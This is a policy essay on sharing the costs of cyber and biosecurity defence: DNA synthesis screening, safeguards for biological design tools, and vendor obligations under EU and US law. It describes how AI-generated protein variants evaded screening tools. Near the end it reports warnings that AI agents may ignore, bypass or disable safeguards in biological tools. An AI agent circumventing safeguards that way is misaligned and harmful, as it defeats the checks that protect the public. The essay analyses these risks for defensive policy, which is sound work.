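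Besides OpenAI's billion-dollar programme, vendors now offer a mix of free, discounted and paid help. Rockwell has published instructions for regaining control of one of the models that attackers locked. In 2024, Microsoft began offering rural American hospitals free security assessments and discounts of up to 75% on some security products. It also charges businesses for continued security updates to Windows 10, whose ordinary support ended in October 2025. The price was $61 per computer for the first year and doubles each year, for up to three years.

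### Part of the product, or a public service?

The case for including protection in the price is strongest when a feature costs the vendor little to provide once it is built. Buyers can't easily judge security, so a cheap plan without basic protection may look like a bargain until something goes wrong. When the buyer is a water utility, the people who drink its water are also at risk, though they didn't choose the plan. If every customer pays slightly more, a bank helps cover the cost of protecting a water plant, which seems reasonable because both benefit from the product.

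Advanced tools cost more to provide than basic ones, because AI scans use a lot of computing and people have to deal with the results. A vendor required to provide these tools for free would raise its prices or avoid small customers. Giving tools away can also hurt competition. A specialist company can't easily sell a detection service if Microsoft includes one with its email, even if the specialist's is better.

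Some evidence suggests that free offers tie customers to a vendor. ProPublica reported in 2024 that Microsoft had given US government agencies free security upgrades, with consultants to install them, and that many agencies found it impractical to switch vendors when the free period ended. Microsoft said it had been responding to an urgent government request. The upgrades may well have both made the agencies safer and helped Microsoft win their business.

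Public money avoids some of these problems. Water is a public service, and a government can fund an engineer for years without hoping to sell the utility anything. EPA already offers water utilities free security assessments, and ASIS International's *OT Cybersecurity Experts Call for More Controls, Grants* reports that experts asked for more grants after the July attacks. The main objection is that taxpayers would pay for manufacturers' mistakes, which would give manufacturers less reason to avoid them. A government could reduce this problem by refusing to fund new equipment that lacks basic protections.

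It therefore makes sense to treat fixes, safe defaults, basic logs and interim guidance as part of the product. They correct or reveal weaknesses in what the vendor sold, and they are cheap to provide to one more customer. Public funds should pay for most of the hands-on work and advanced tools at utilities that can't afford them, and each utility should be free to choose its supplier. If a supplier connected a controller to the internet without protection, it should pay to fix that.

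### Selling the cure

A vendor that earns money by protecting customers from flaws in its own software has less reason to fix them. According to ITPro, Moynihan saw a version of this problem in the AI companies, which he said develop the software and also want to sell the bank their help. Seemant Sehgal objected to the August letter on similar grounds, and the letter does ask governments to support hospitals and water utilities "through trusted security providers and partners", according to TheWrap.

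Banning vendors from selling security would probably do more harm than good, because a vendor often knows best how to protect its own product and can lose customers if the product is flawed. Charging for security updates to old versions is also defensible, since the updates cost money to produce and the price encourages customers to upgrade. But this argument is much weaker if customers would have to replace a working machine to upgrade, or if the vendor chose to end support early.

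Alternatives can protect customers from the worst of this conflict. A vendor should give rival security products the same logs and technical information that its own product uses. If it offers a free trial, it should state at the start what the product will cost after the trial, and let customers take their records when they leave. A small utility should also be able to get advice on what it needs from someone who isn't selling security products, such as the EPA's assessors.

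## What should sellers of synthetic DNA and screening software check?

Unlike a software vendor, a seller of synthetic DNA has to act before it ships an order. Someone who designs a dangerous genetic sequence, with or without AI, has only a text file until somebody makes the DNA. Biosecurity specialists call DNA synthesis a chokepoint because many designs must pass through a limited number of companies and machines.

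The concern is older than today's AI. Stewart recounts in *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination* that scientists first made a virus (polio) from synthetic DNA in 2002. In 2017 two Canadian scientists re-created horsepox, an extinct relative of smallpox, for about $100,000. They bought the DNA by mail order, according to CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*. They were trying to improve vaccines and cancer treatments, but their success alarmed people worried about smallpox.

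Screening DNA orders covers one step that many attackers, but not all, would need. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University, quoted by 王 (2026) in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, points out that people can alter DNA in many ways without making it from scratch. A screening failure would not necessarily lead to disaster, because a buyer still needs laboratory skill, which most participants in the novice trial lacked even with AI's help.

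### From order to shipment

A customer sends the seller a file containing the DNA sequence they want to order. Software compares it with databases of known pathogens and toxins and flags any "sequence of concern", meaning a stretch linked to something dangerous. The lists behind these databases can be short. CSIS counts 63 pathogens and toxins on the main US list of regulated agents, and about 150 when it adds those under export control.

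A match proves little by itself, because harmless organisms share many genes with dangerous ones. Suppose a seller receives 100,000 orders a year, one of them dangerous, and its software wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Staff would have to review about 1,000 false alarms to find the one real threat. These numbers are invented, but Stewart says typical screening produces many false positives, which people then have to review at some expense. Setting the software to flag more orders would catch more threats, but it would also give tired reviewers more reason to approve orders without checking them carefully.

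The seller then has to decide whether the customer has a good reason to want the sequence. A vaccine laboratory may need a gene from a dangerous virus, so the seller checks who the customer is, where they work and what they plan to do. Jason Gammack, who runs the synthetic DNA company Ansa Biotechnologies, admits in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that this step can involve subjective judgement, and he wants standards that an auditor could check.

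Finally, the seller makes the DNA or refuses the order, reports any suspicion it can't resolve, and keeps a record. Records help because some orders look suspicious only when compared with others. They also let investigators trace dangerous material to the buyer, which may deter some people. But the seller then holds years of customers' confidential designs, so it has to protect its computers well.

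### Who controls which check?

The DNA seller deals with the customer and decides whether to ship, but it often relies on another organisation's software to recognise a threat. As with antivirus software, any improvement or flaw in the tool affects every seller that uses it. The software supplier should therefore test its tool against new design methods and fix any gaps it finds. The seller still has to install the updates and review the matches, since no one else can refuse the order.

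Benchtop synthesisers are harder to control because they make DNA in the customer's own laboratory, where no seller sees what is being made. ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening* describes US health department guidance, which recommends that manufacturers verify their customers and that sequences of concern be identified before the machine makes them. A manufacturer can verify the customer at the time of sale, but the sequence check has to be built into the machine and keep working for years, perhaps after the first owner has sold it.

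Securing benchtop machines is the most neglected of the three jobs. Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that funds biosecurity work, knows of nobody working on it full time, according to *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian, 2026).

### The Paraphrase Project

Comparing orders with known threats works only if a new threat resembles a known one. Biological design tools can rewrite a protein's sequence in ways meant to preserve its function. Microsoft led a study, the Paraphrase Project, to test whether screening software would detect the rewritten versions.

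In a study published in *Science* in October 2025, Bruce Wittmann and colleagues used openly available AI design software to generate more than 70,000 variants of 72 proteins of concern, then ran them through four screening tools. The tools did not reliably detect the variants. After suppliers updated their software, the tools caught an average of about 97% of the variants that seemed most likely to still work.

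The test was entirely computational. The researchers made none of the proteins, so they relied on predictions of which variants would keep their function. Some of the 3% that the tools missed may be useless, and so may some of the variants they caught. The 97% is therefore a detection rate for one collection of designs and doesn't measure the chance of stopping an attack.

The result also reflects the design software of the time. In November 2026, Monrad and colleagues warned that AI agents may have made many current screening methods inadequate unless they are updated further. A supplier that fixed its tool in response to the Paraphrase Project has met its duty for that set of designs, but it will have to update the tool again.

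Microsoft's *Strengthening biosecurity in the era of AI* compares the project to cybersecurity. The comparison is good because the researchers followed the pattern of coordinated disclosure, working privately with the suppliers and publishing after the repairs.

But they kept the most sensitive data and methods restricted after publication. Researchers who want them have to apply to IBBIS, a non-profit that promotes safeguards in biotechnology. People who find software flaws usually publish the details eventually, because customers can install a patch. A method for disguising proteins, however, might still work against sellers that use other screening tools, or against future tools. The restrictions make the 97% harder for outsiders to check, but they seem reasonable if vetted researchers can still get access.

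They also make it harder to pressure a slow supplier. Google's security team can tell a software vendor that it will publish a flaw after a deadline, but publishing a way around DNA screening would endanger people who have no connection with the supplier. A government tester that can withdraw a supplier's certification can apply the same pressure more safely.

### Do sellers actually screen?

Even good screening software doesn't help if sellers don't use it or if they ship flagged orders anyway. In the best-known test of this, Kevin Esvelt's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, with the FBI's approval, placed disguised orders for pieces of the 1918 influenza virus with 38 providers, and 36 of them shipped the material.

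The result is alarming, but the sellers have some defence. The buyer had ties to a real biosecurity organisation, so a careful seller might have investigated the customer and still shipped. No single shipment contained a working virus. The test is also weak evidence of how the same companies would have treated someone with no credentials. However, a customer's good reputation is a poor excuse if the seller never noticed what it was shipping, and the researchers' disguises were simple.

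The test also predates the Paraphrase Project updates and the new US policy, so the failure rate may have changed. Monrad and colleagues want 90% of providers to identify sequences of concern correctly in realistic tests by 2030. To measure progress toward that target, someone will have to keep placing test orders, with the authorities' agreement, and publish the overall results without naming the sellers that failed.

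### Fifteen months late

DNA companies began regulating themselves in 2009, when several formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. Its members agreed on a common way to check orders and customers, which they updated in 2017, according to The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing*. Membership is voluntary. Gammack, whose company takes part in the industry's screening, calls the arrangement "largely an honor system".

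The US government added a financial incentive in April 2024 with OSTP's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, issued under President Biden's executive order on AI. Researchers with federal life-science funding were to buy synthetic DNA and benchtop machines for making it only from companies that followed the framework.

In May 2025, President Trump ordered that the 2024 framework be revised or replaced, and for the next year and a half it was unclear what applied. An analysis for the California Legislature noted that the order didn't expressly cancel the framework, although Pennsylvania State University's website described it as paused. Ram (2026) pointed out in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that sellers also had a new standard to meet from 13 October. They were supposed to catch sequences that are dangerous because of what they do, even if nothing similar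 is on a government list. The government had promised guidance on how to do this but had not issued it by early October.

The replacement came on 5 November 2026, 15 months after its deadline. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that researchers with federal life-science funding will have to buy from certified suppliers. These suppliers must check every order above a minimum length with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. They must also verify customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. The policy takes effect in stages and will be fully in force in October 2027.

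It divides the work sensibly among screening software suppliers, DNA sellers and makers of benchtop DNA synthesizers. NIST will test both screening software and DNA sellers, so companies will no longer just vouch for themselves. Verified suppliers of screening software will report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI. New benchtop synthesizers will have to block any job that verified screening software hasn't approved, with limited exceptions for offline work.

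The penalties fall mostly on the buyers. A researcher can lose their funding over a violation and be barred from federal grants for up to five years, and the violation can count against their whole institution. Universities will therefore want to know where their DNA comes from, which should move business towards certified sellers. Drew Endy of Stanford University told *Science* that moving from voluntary to verified screening was real progress, as 王 reports.

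The policy has large gaps, though. It doesn't cover companies, laboratories or individuals without federal money. It applies only to new benchtop machines, and only encourages manufacturers to buy back old ones. Esvelt thinks the minimum length leaves another gap. NIST's duties also depend on funding that it may not receive, which is a serious weakness because the policy relies on NIST to write the standards, verify the software and test the sellers.

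### Congress and California

Congress could extend screening to all sellers. Republican senator Tom Cotton, with Democrat Amy Klobuchar, introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act (S. 3741) in January 2026. It would direct the Commerce Department to require sellers to screen orders and customers. It would also set up a place at NIST to test biosecurity tools, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. August Pfluger and Chrissy Houlahan have a narrower bill in the House, H.R. 10197.

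By mid-November Congress had passed neither bill. NTI wants the sponsors to combine them and aim for enactment early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. The sponsors would have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed by then. NTI also wants the final law to cover resellers and sales to foreign customers, with binding rules within a year and a review every two years.

California acted first, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1864 on 30 September 2026. Under the state's usual timetable, the law takes effect in January. It covers companies that make synthetic DNA or benchtop machines in California or sell them to customers there, regardless of who funds the customer. These companies must follow the 2024 federal framework and post a public statement that they do. The law also makes compulsory anything the framework says a company "should" do. The text in GovBuddy's *AB 1864*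 (2026) sets a maximum penalty of $5,000 a day, which only the state's attorney general can seek.

AB 1864 adopts the September 2024 version of the framework and rules out any later federal version unless the state legislature changes the law. Five weeks after Newsom signed the bill, the federal government replaced that framework. California also delayed the framework's stricter October 2026 provisions by a year. For some time, a seller may therefore have to follow one set of rules for a Californian company and another for a federally funded university nearby.

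Fixing the version of the federal guidelines lets a company see exactly what the law requires and prevents the federal government from weakening those requirements. But a fixed version suits screening badly because design tools change much faster than statutes. Supporters told the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1864 (Berman)* (2026) hearing that the state's health department would be able to adopt newer federal guidelines. The final law doesn't give the department that power, which would be worth restoring.

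### Proposals in Europe and Britain

The biosecurity measures in the Biotech Act, which the European Commission proposed in December 2025, would legally require sellers of synthetic DNA and benchtop machines to screen, but only once the European Parliament and the member states agree on a text. Britain published voluntary screening guidance for both sellers and their customers in October 2024.

Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, counts these and one in New Zealand among several parallel efforts. She thinks access to the American market may spread screening faster than diplomacy would. For instance, a British seller will need certification to supply federally funded American laboratories, whatever British law requires. This incentive could work well for companies with many American customers but hardly at all for those with none.

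### Are AI companies passing on the burden?

In the letter of 3 June 2026, the heads of four AI companies backed compulsory screening and asked Congress to require record-keeping. Scientists and security experts also signed it, including the Nobel laureate David Baker, according to The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists*. Two think tanks, the Institute for Progress and the Foundation for American Innovation, organised the letter.

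The AI companies' request looks convenient for them, because they sell products that may help people design or make pathogens and they asked another industry to do more checking. In the letter, reproduced in GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), they ask legislators to act and describe what DNA sellers should do, but make no new commitment themselves. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* even presents screening's burden falling mainly on DNA sellers instead of model developers as an advantage.

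The signatories reply that screening makes sense whatever one thinks about AI. History supports them, since DNA companies formed their consortium 13 years before ChatGPT appeared, and California legislators proposed compulsory rules in 2020 and 2021. Newsom vetoed the 2021 bill, partly because of how it would fund the programme and partly because he doubted that a patchwork of state and federal rules was the best approach. The signatories also admit that evidence about the present threat from AI is "genuinely mixed".

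Many DNA sellers also want the rules. Gammack, which signed the letter, says that companies that skip screening can win orders from companies that screen. Sellers therefore have a commercial interest in a legal requirement, which would stop rivals from undercutting them. Hopkins lists regulatory capture among the risks, because the regulated companies might shape the rules to suit themselves. Large sellers could, for example, favour paperwork that they can afford but new competitors can't. Still, it is hard to argue that AI companies are forcing this duty on an industry that has asked for it.

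The charge is more convincing when applied to the extra work AI creates. Sellers had reason to screen before today's AI, but much less reason to recognise thousands of AI-made variants of a toxin, or to predict what an unfamiliar sequence does. The developers whose tools made this work necessary should help pay for it, by the same reasoning that applied to an expensive software redesign.

Some AI companies already contribute. Microsoft led the Paraphrase Project and worked with suppliers to repair the screening software. Anthropic supported AB 1864, which was politically useful but required little of the company. AI companies could also pay for independent tests and help maintain free screening software. Both would be better evidence of good faith than another letter, and would cost little compared with the sums these companies are offering for cyber defence.

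Screening doesn't excuse a model developer from having its own safeguards either. Christine Wormuth, the president of NTI, signed the letter but wants screening to be one of several layers, and mentions controlling access to powerful biological tools as another. A developer can refuse to help long before anyone places an order, and that refusal still hinders an attacker who later finds a careless seller.

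### A small seller's costs

Much of the cost of screening doesn't depend on how many orders a company receives. Suppose a trained reviewer and the necessary systems cost $150,000 a year. A seller with 500,000 orders would pay 30 cents an order, while one with 3,000 would pay $50. Customers might not notice an extra 30 cents, but many would leave a small company that charged an extra $50 an order. Gammack adds that screening delays some orders and sometimes means turning away a sale.

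Under the new federal policy, a small seller could avoid this cost by giving up federally funded customers. NTI notes that companies serving only private customers have little reason to pay for screening. The policy could improve checks at most sellers while leaving a few that specialise in customers they aren't required to check. A law that covered every sale would remove that option, but it could drive small companies out of business unless they received some help.

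Help for small sellers needn't be expensive. IBBIS offers an open-source screening tool, the Common Mechanism, and other organisations also make screening software. Hopkins recommends expanding the American industry that screens orders on sellers' behalf, which would let several small companies share the same expert reviewers. Government funding could also let NIST verify small companies' systems for free. Small sellers should still meet the same standard as large ones, because a dangerous order does the same harm whichever company ships it.

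### Orders from abroad

A buyer refused by sellers in one country may try sellers in another. ChinaTalk estimates that China has about 34% of the world's DNA providers, and recommends putting screening on the agenda for talks between the United States and China. Both governments have reason to agree, because a pandemic wouldn't stay in the country where it began. Screening is also easier to negotiate than limits on AI models, since neither side would have to slow its AI industry.

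AB 1864 applies to foreign companies that sell to Californians, but a court order has little effect on a small firm with no office or property in the United States. Customs is a weak second check because dangerous and harmless DNA look the same in a tube. Homeland Security Newswire's *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology* reports that border agents can seize suspicious biological material but have no standard way to identify it.

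Monrad and colleagues therefore aim for more than 80% of providers worldwide to screen by 2030, and want attackers to be unable to tell which ones don't. The second condition matters a great deal because a buyer who knew which providers don't screen could order from them and never be caught. If 80% of providers screened and caught 90% of dangerous orders, a buyer who chose a provider at random would be caught 72% of the time.

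This conflicts with other parts of the policy. AB 1864 requires sellers to post public statements that they comply, and federally funded researchers need to know which suppliers are certified. Both help honest buyers, but they may also help someone work out which sellers have neither. Secrecy could reduce the problem for a while. The more lasting answer is to bring the remaining sellers into the system, first by helping those that want to screen but can't afford it, and then by refusing market access to those that won't screen.

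## Should makers of biological design software build in safeguards?

A DNA seller sees a design only when somebody orders the DNA. The maker of the design software might have been able to act earlier, by refusing the request, recording who the user was or marking the design. But the makers of this software are often academics who gave it away, so it is harder to say what they are responsible for and how anyone would enforce it.

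### Software without a company behind it

A chatbot usually answers questions in ordinary language and runs on a company's computers, where the company can see what each account asks. A biological design tool takes in and produces technical data. For example, a researcher might give it the shape of a protein found on tumour cells and get back the amino acid sequences of several proteins that should stick to it. The researcher has to choose the right tool, prepare the input, interpret the output and then test the design in a laboratory.

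A university group can often build a biological design tool with modest computing power and public data, then publish it with a scientific paper. Anyone who downloads the tool can run it privately, so its developers cannot monitor requests or close a user's account. Zakaria (2026) notes in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* that existing safety rules were designed for language models and rely on measures such as content filters and refusals.

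Biological design tools also pose a different danger from chatbots, which might help a beginner do what experts already can. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* warns that some biological tools could make deadlier attacks possible. This would mostly help people who already have the skills to use the tools. Today's tools are still poor at predicting how easily an altered pathogen would spread or how ill it would make people, partly because nobody has the data to train them on.

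### Thirteen tools of concern

The research institute RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British think tank, surveyed these tools for an index published in September 2025. They found 1,131 tools from 76 countries and sorted them into eight categories, including protein engineering, vaccine design and the prediction of pathogens' properties. They then gave each of 57 leading tools a single score that combined how useful its abilities would be for misuse, how mature it was and how easily people could get it.

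RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* reports that 13 of the 57 tools were rated "Red", meaning high concern. Another 15 were "Amber", meaning they needed closer review case by case, and the other 29 needed no immediate action. Several of the Red tools could help with tasks such as predicting which mutations might let a pandemic pathogen escape people's immunity, and eight of the 13 were fully open source.

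The researchers scored only leading biological tools, so the 23% figure can't be applied to all of them. Tools that are easy to get presumably score higher for that reason, which partly explains the share of Red tools that are open. A Red rating means that a tool needs thorough testing, not that it has been shown to help an attacker.

*AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*, by Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues, points out that the index doesn't name the 57 tools. Naming them might have shown attackers which tools to look for. But a university group can't tell from the index whether its tool is one of the 13, so it can hardly act on the finding.

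A separate survey of 375 biological AI tools found that only about 3%, or roughly 11, had any safeguards in 2025. Many of these tools probably don't need safeguards, so the low share is less alarming than it seems. It would be more useful to know how many of the 13 Red tools had them.

These figures are already old for such a fast-moving field. Most of the 57 tools were less than 18 months old when the researchers studied them. RAND is building an online observatory to assess new tools as they appear, but its description of the project still gives the 2025 results.

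### Leaving out data and refusing requests

Carter and Wheeler's *Developing Guardrails for AI Biodesign Tools* draws on interviews with more than 20 experts to identify safeguards that developers could try. One is to train a tool without data about viruses and toxins, in the hope that it will be bad at designing them.

Leaving out training data is one of the few safeguards that could survive open release, because there is no filter for a user to delete. However, someone could download the missing sequences from a public database and train the tool on them. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that further training may partly restore what a developer left out, and that general-purpose AI systems could help people do it. Carter and Wheeler say only that leaving out data "might" prevent dangerous designs. It probably delays people who can't retrain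 a model more than it delays a well-funded laboratory.

Leaving sensitive data out of training could also hinder medical research considerably. People who design vaccines and antiviral drugs need tools that can model viruses, and so do those who modify viruses to carry genes into patients' cells. A developer could reduce this problem by training two versions, releasing the one without the sensitive data and giving the full one only to vetted researchers.

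Another safeguard is to check what users enter and what the tool produces, then refuse anything dangerous or send it to a person for review. Developers can use methods from DNA screening, but these struggle to recognise threats that don't resemble known ones. Unlike DNA sellers, however, developers can see where a design began. If a user enters a known toxin and asks for a hundred variants, the request is suspicious even if no screening software would recognise the results.

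These checks work only while the developer runs the tool, because anyone who downloads an open-source tool can remove them. They also require someone to look at confidential designs, which drug companies will dislike, and some legitimate vaccine research will set off false alarms.

### Vetting the users

A developer can instead control who uses the tool. NTI's *Safeguarding against global catastrophe* outlines a framework for doing this by rating a tool's risk, giving users different levels of access, and checking that they are legitimate. Vetted access does less harm to medicine than removing data does, because an approved vaccine laboratory gets the full tool.

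Large companies can already limit access to trusted users. Google DeepMind's *Our approach to bioresilience* (2026) promises trusted researchers access to the company's latest systems for designing vaccines and other treatments. But a university group with two programmers can't easily check the identity of a user in another country, and it may not have the money to keep a service running after its grant ends.

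Carter and Wheeler therefore suggest a shared platform that would host tools for many developers and limit access to legitimate users. It would also be easy to use and provide computing resources and ways to collaborate. This seems the most promising way to introduce vetting, because scientists would have a reason to use the platform even if they didn't care about biosecurity. But Carter and Wheeler have only proposed a pilot project, and they also want better information on how people get these tools now and why they choose one route over another.

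Vetting has no effect on copies that people have already downloaded. The Frontier Model Forum also expects AI systems to become better at imitating restricted tools using published papers and open-source software. A developer who withholds a program but publishes full instructions for building it may therefore delay misuse only briefly.

### Records that travel with a design

The remaining safeguards are meant to help DNA sellers with a problem described in NTI's *Improving Biosecurity through Metadata Capture*. When an order looks like nothing in nature, sellers decide what to do case by case.

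NTI and the software company Lattice Automation have designed and piloted a standard record that could accompany such an order. According to NTI's *A Proposal for Biodesign Metadata Exchange for Use in Biosecurity*, the record would contain the design's origin, editing history and intended use. A reviewer can approve a strange sequence much sooner if the record shows that it began as a harmless enzyme and that a researcher changed it in 40 small steps to tolerate heat.

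Carter and Wheeler propose adding a cryptographic signature to such records, so that a seller can tell if someone has altered one. The signature can't show that the stated purpose is true. It also doesn't work well with open release, because a downloaded tool can't safely store the secret key that creates signatures, and a user can leave the record out. A missing record would be suspicious only if most honest customers supplied one, and doing so could reveal a company's research plans if the record included a full editing history.

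### Google's watermark for proteins

A watermark puts the information in the design itself. On 30 September 2026, *SynthID Bio* (Kohli, Stutz and colleagues, 2026) announced Google DeepMind's watermarking methods for synthetic biology. Many positions in a protein can hold any of several amino acids, and the protein will still work. The design software can make some of these choices in a pattern that looks ordinary but can be detected with the right key. DeepMind says the mark can still be checked on the physical protein.

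Help Net Security's *Google's SynthID Bio can watermark AI-designed protein binders without breaking them* (2026) describes the main test. DeepMind designed binders, proteins that attach to a chosen target, for three targets, one of them part of the virus that causes COVID-19. In the laboratory, watermarked designs were as likely to work, attached as strongly and were as varied as unmarked ones. The watermark seems to do little harm to this kind of protein. It may do more harm to other kinds, such as enzymes that depend on the exact position of a few amino acids.

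DeepMind is also working with a laboratory at Stanford University and the Arc Institute, a research organisation, to mark entire genomes. They used Evo 2, an AI model that designs DNA, to produce a marked genome for a virus that infects bacteria. Early tests showed that the marked viruses work, but the researchers have not yet published the details.

A DNA seller would treat a design tool's mark in a sequence as a reassuring sign. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* explains that if developers put the mark only in tools with other safeguards, a marked sequence is likely to be safe. An unmarked sequence could come from nature, an older tool or an attacker, so the seller can infer very little from a missing mark.

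An attacker would want to forge the mark, or trick a trusted tool into marking a dangerous design, rather than remove it, because the mark makes a seller less suspicious. DeepMind admits that it hasn't solved deliberate tampering, and Help Net Security notes that DeepMind's announcement calls detection near-perfect without giving a rate. For now a seller could reasonably use the mark to shorten the review of an unfamiliar order, but should still screen the sequence and check the customer.

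DeepMind built a version of the watermark into the trained parameters of AlphaFold 3, its model for predicting the shapes of proteins and other molecules, so anyone who runs the model with those parameters gets marked results. But if a tool that marks everything it produces is released openly, anyone can run it privately, and the watermark identifies the tool without showing whether the user was vetted. *Protein design, generative AI and biological security* adds that altering a protein may change its watermark and make it harder to trace.

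Watermarks may be better than detailed records at protecting trade secrets. *Enhancing privacy in biosecurity with watermarked protein design* proposes a mark that can be verified locally, which would keep the design private. The mark could also carry information about the designer, which would give companies a commercial reason to use it.

### When an AI agent operates the tool

The difficulty of using biological design tools has itself been a safeguard, and AI agents may weaken it. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) found that agents could choose suitable biological tools and begin using them, which might reduce the expertise a user needs. The study doesn't show that an agent can complete a dangerous design, and the researchers recommend testing agents' design abilities next.

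When a user asks an agent to improve a protein, the agent might use one tool to predict the protein's shape, another to suggest changes and a third to rank the results. The agent's developer can see the conversation and the commands sent to each tool, but may not know what the resulting sequence would do. The makers of the tools understand the biology better, but each sees at most one step and doesn't know the user's purpose. If the tools run on the user's own computer, their makers see nothing.

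The Frontier Model Forum, which represents the agent developers, concludes in its July brief that no single party can manage the risk. It cites recent experiments suggesting that safeguards inside a biological tool won't be enough on their own, because an agent may ignore, bypass or disable them. It also warns that monitoring built for chatbots may miss warning signs spread across many commands, files and pieces of code. For riskier work, it suggests restricting access, requiring extra authorisation, keeping logs and having a person review what the agent does.

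These are sensible measures, but the Forum could have been firmer than saying only that developers "may" be well placed to take them. When a company hosts an agent, it should have the main duty to monitor the agent's work, because it is often the only party that can see the whole sequence of steps and stop it. The toolmaker shouldn't have to guess the purpose of a request it never sees, but it can tell agent developers which uses of its tool are dangerous and how to recognise them.

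A company that connects an agent to biological tools, such as one selling automated drug design, should test the combined system, like anyone else who builds a system around a model. But if an attacker connects an open-weight agent to downloaded tools, none of these companies can monitor the work or intervene. The company the attacker orders DNA from may then be the first outsider to see the design.

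### What open science would lose

Many scientists would object to restrictions even if the restrictions prevented misuse. Other researchers can check a published tool, find its errors and build on it without asking permission. Vetting tends to favour people at well-known institutions, and a capable researcher at a small university in a poorer country may have nobody to vouch for them. These tools help to design medicines and vaccines, so restrictions that delay this work could also lead to deaths.

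The drawbacks of these restrictions are also more certain than their benefits. Developers in 24 countries made the 57 tools in the RAND and CLTR index, so a group that restricts its work may only send users to a foreign competitor. Nobody has shown that any of these tools has contributed to an attack.

The main reply is that a group can relax restricted access later but can't undo an open release. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) reports that RAND wants to protect biological tools and datasets even though they contribute to some of today's most exciting medical advances. Starting with restricted access is a reasonable precaution for a tool that could help make a pathogen much more dangerous, but the fact that a release can't be undone is a poor reason to restrict a tool that designs enzymes for washing powder.

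### A duty for the most capable tools

Limiting the duty to the few most capable tools would meet much of the objection. Suppose, for illustration, that it costs $100,000 a year to host a tool and vet its users:

1,131 × $100,000 = $113 million a year

13 × $100,000 = $1.3 million a year

The smaller sum would cover the tools that raised the most concern and leave more than a thousand others unaffected. Public funders or AI companies could afford it, so university groups wouldn't have to pay.

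Somebody would have to identify those tools, preferably before their release. The computing power used in training is a common way to pick out the most powerful chatbots, but GovAI says it is unclear how well computing power predicts what a biological tool can do. RAND plans a voluntary calculator that will estimate a tool's risk and suggest safeguards, based on the features and release plans its developer enters. RAND says the calculator won't serve as a safety certificate. Developers who are eager to publish may rate their own tools as safer than they are, so an independent expert should test any tool that scores high.

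A university group may have no compliance staff, but it usually has a funder, who can ask for this assessment before paying for the work. A grant condition would cover many academic developers who have no customers or accounts, but not those who fund their own research.

Watching only a few tools carries a risk. Zakaria warns that fixed categories can miss dangers that arise when people combine technologies, and an AI agent might combine several tools that each seem harmless. Assessors would therefore have to revise the list of watched tools often and test tools together with current agents.

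The eight Red tools that were already open source in 2025 will remain available whatever their makers do now. But the makers can still have the next version tested before deciding whether to release it as open source.

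## What does the law require of vendors now?

The law has historically required very little of software vendors. The European Union is changing this with two laws, neither of which fully applies yet. One requires vendors to build secure products and keep fixing them, and the other requires them to compensate people injured by defective ones. The United States has no general federal law of either kind, so an American vendor's duties depend mostly on its contracts, its public promises and whether it sells to the government. Britain relies on a voluntary code for most business software. None of these rules requires a vendor to give defensive tools to people who never bought its products. Separate laws cover the screening of synthetic DNA.

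### Secure products as a condition of sale

Under the Cyber Resilience Act, which the European Union adopted in October 2024, companies will have to meet security requirements before selling most connected products in the EU, from phone apps to industrial controllers. The main duties fall on the manufacturer, which means whoever develops a product, or has someone else develop it, and markets it under their own name. These duties apply whether or not the company charges for the product, and wherever it is based. An importer that puts its own brand on another firm's router takes on the manufacturer's duties, and so does a company that substantially modifies a product and supplies it to others.

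Medical devices, cars and certified aviation equipment have their own rules and fall outside the Act. Most standalone cloud services also fall outside it, according to Mondaq's *24-hour Reporting Deadline Under The EU Cyber Resilience Act Now In Effect*. Mondaq's *Incident Reporting Under The EU Cyber Resilience Act* gives the example of an insurer whose phone app runs on Amazon's servers. The insurer has to report an incident that affects its app, but not one that affects Amazon's infrastructure.

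From 11 December 2027, a manufacturer may not put a product on the EU market with "known exploitable vulnerabilities". The product must have secure default settings, keep out unauthorised users and record relevant activity. Automatic updates must be on by default where they suit the product, so the maker of a pump controller can leave them out if they would be dangerous. The manufacturer must fix flaws "without delay" and normally provide security updates free of charge, separately from new features where technically feasible.

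The manufacturer also has to choose a support period that reflects how long people are likely to use the product, and state the end date at the time of purchase. The minimum is five years, unless people will use the product for less time. A company whose refrigeration controllers typically run for 15 years couldn't choose the minimum. During the support period, a software company can stop fixing an older version only if its customers can move to the latest one for free and without paying for new hardware.

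A ban on selling products with known flaws could reward companies that avoid looking for them. The Act partly prevents this by requiring regular security tests. The requirements don't mention AI scanners, but a legal briefing on Mondaq suggests that regulators may increasingly ask whether companies use AI tools to find flaws in their own software. It would be reasonable to ask this of a large vendor, which could hardly claim that it couldn't afford a search that cost as little as the one that found Java4Shell. A small vendor might have a better excuse for missing flaws, at least those that only the most restricted models can find.

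Most manufacturers can assess their own compliance, though firewalls and a few other security products need an outside assessor. A company that breaks the main security or reporting rules faces a fine of up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. National authorities can also order it to correct, withdraw or recall a product.

### Responsibility for other people's code

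Manufacturers must exercise "due diligence" over the components they build into their products, including free open-source code. They must also keep a machine-readable list of at least the main components. Such a list would help a hospital looking for hidden copies of Java, but manufacturers don't have to give it to customers.

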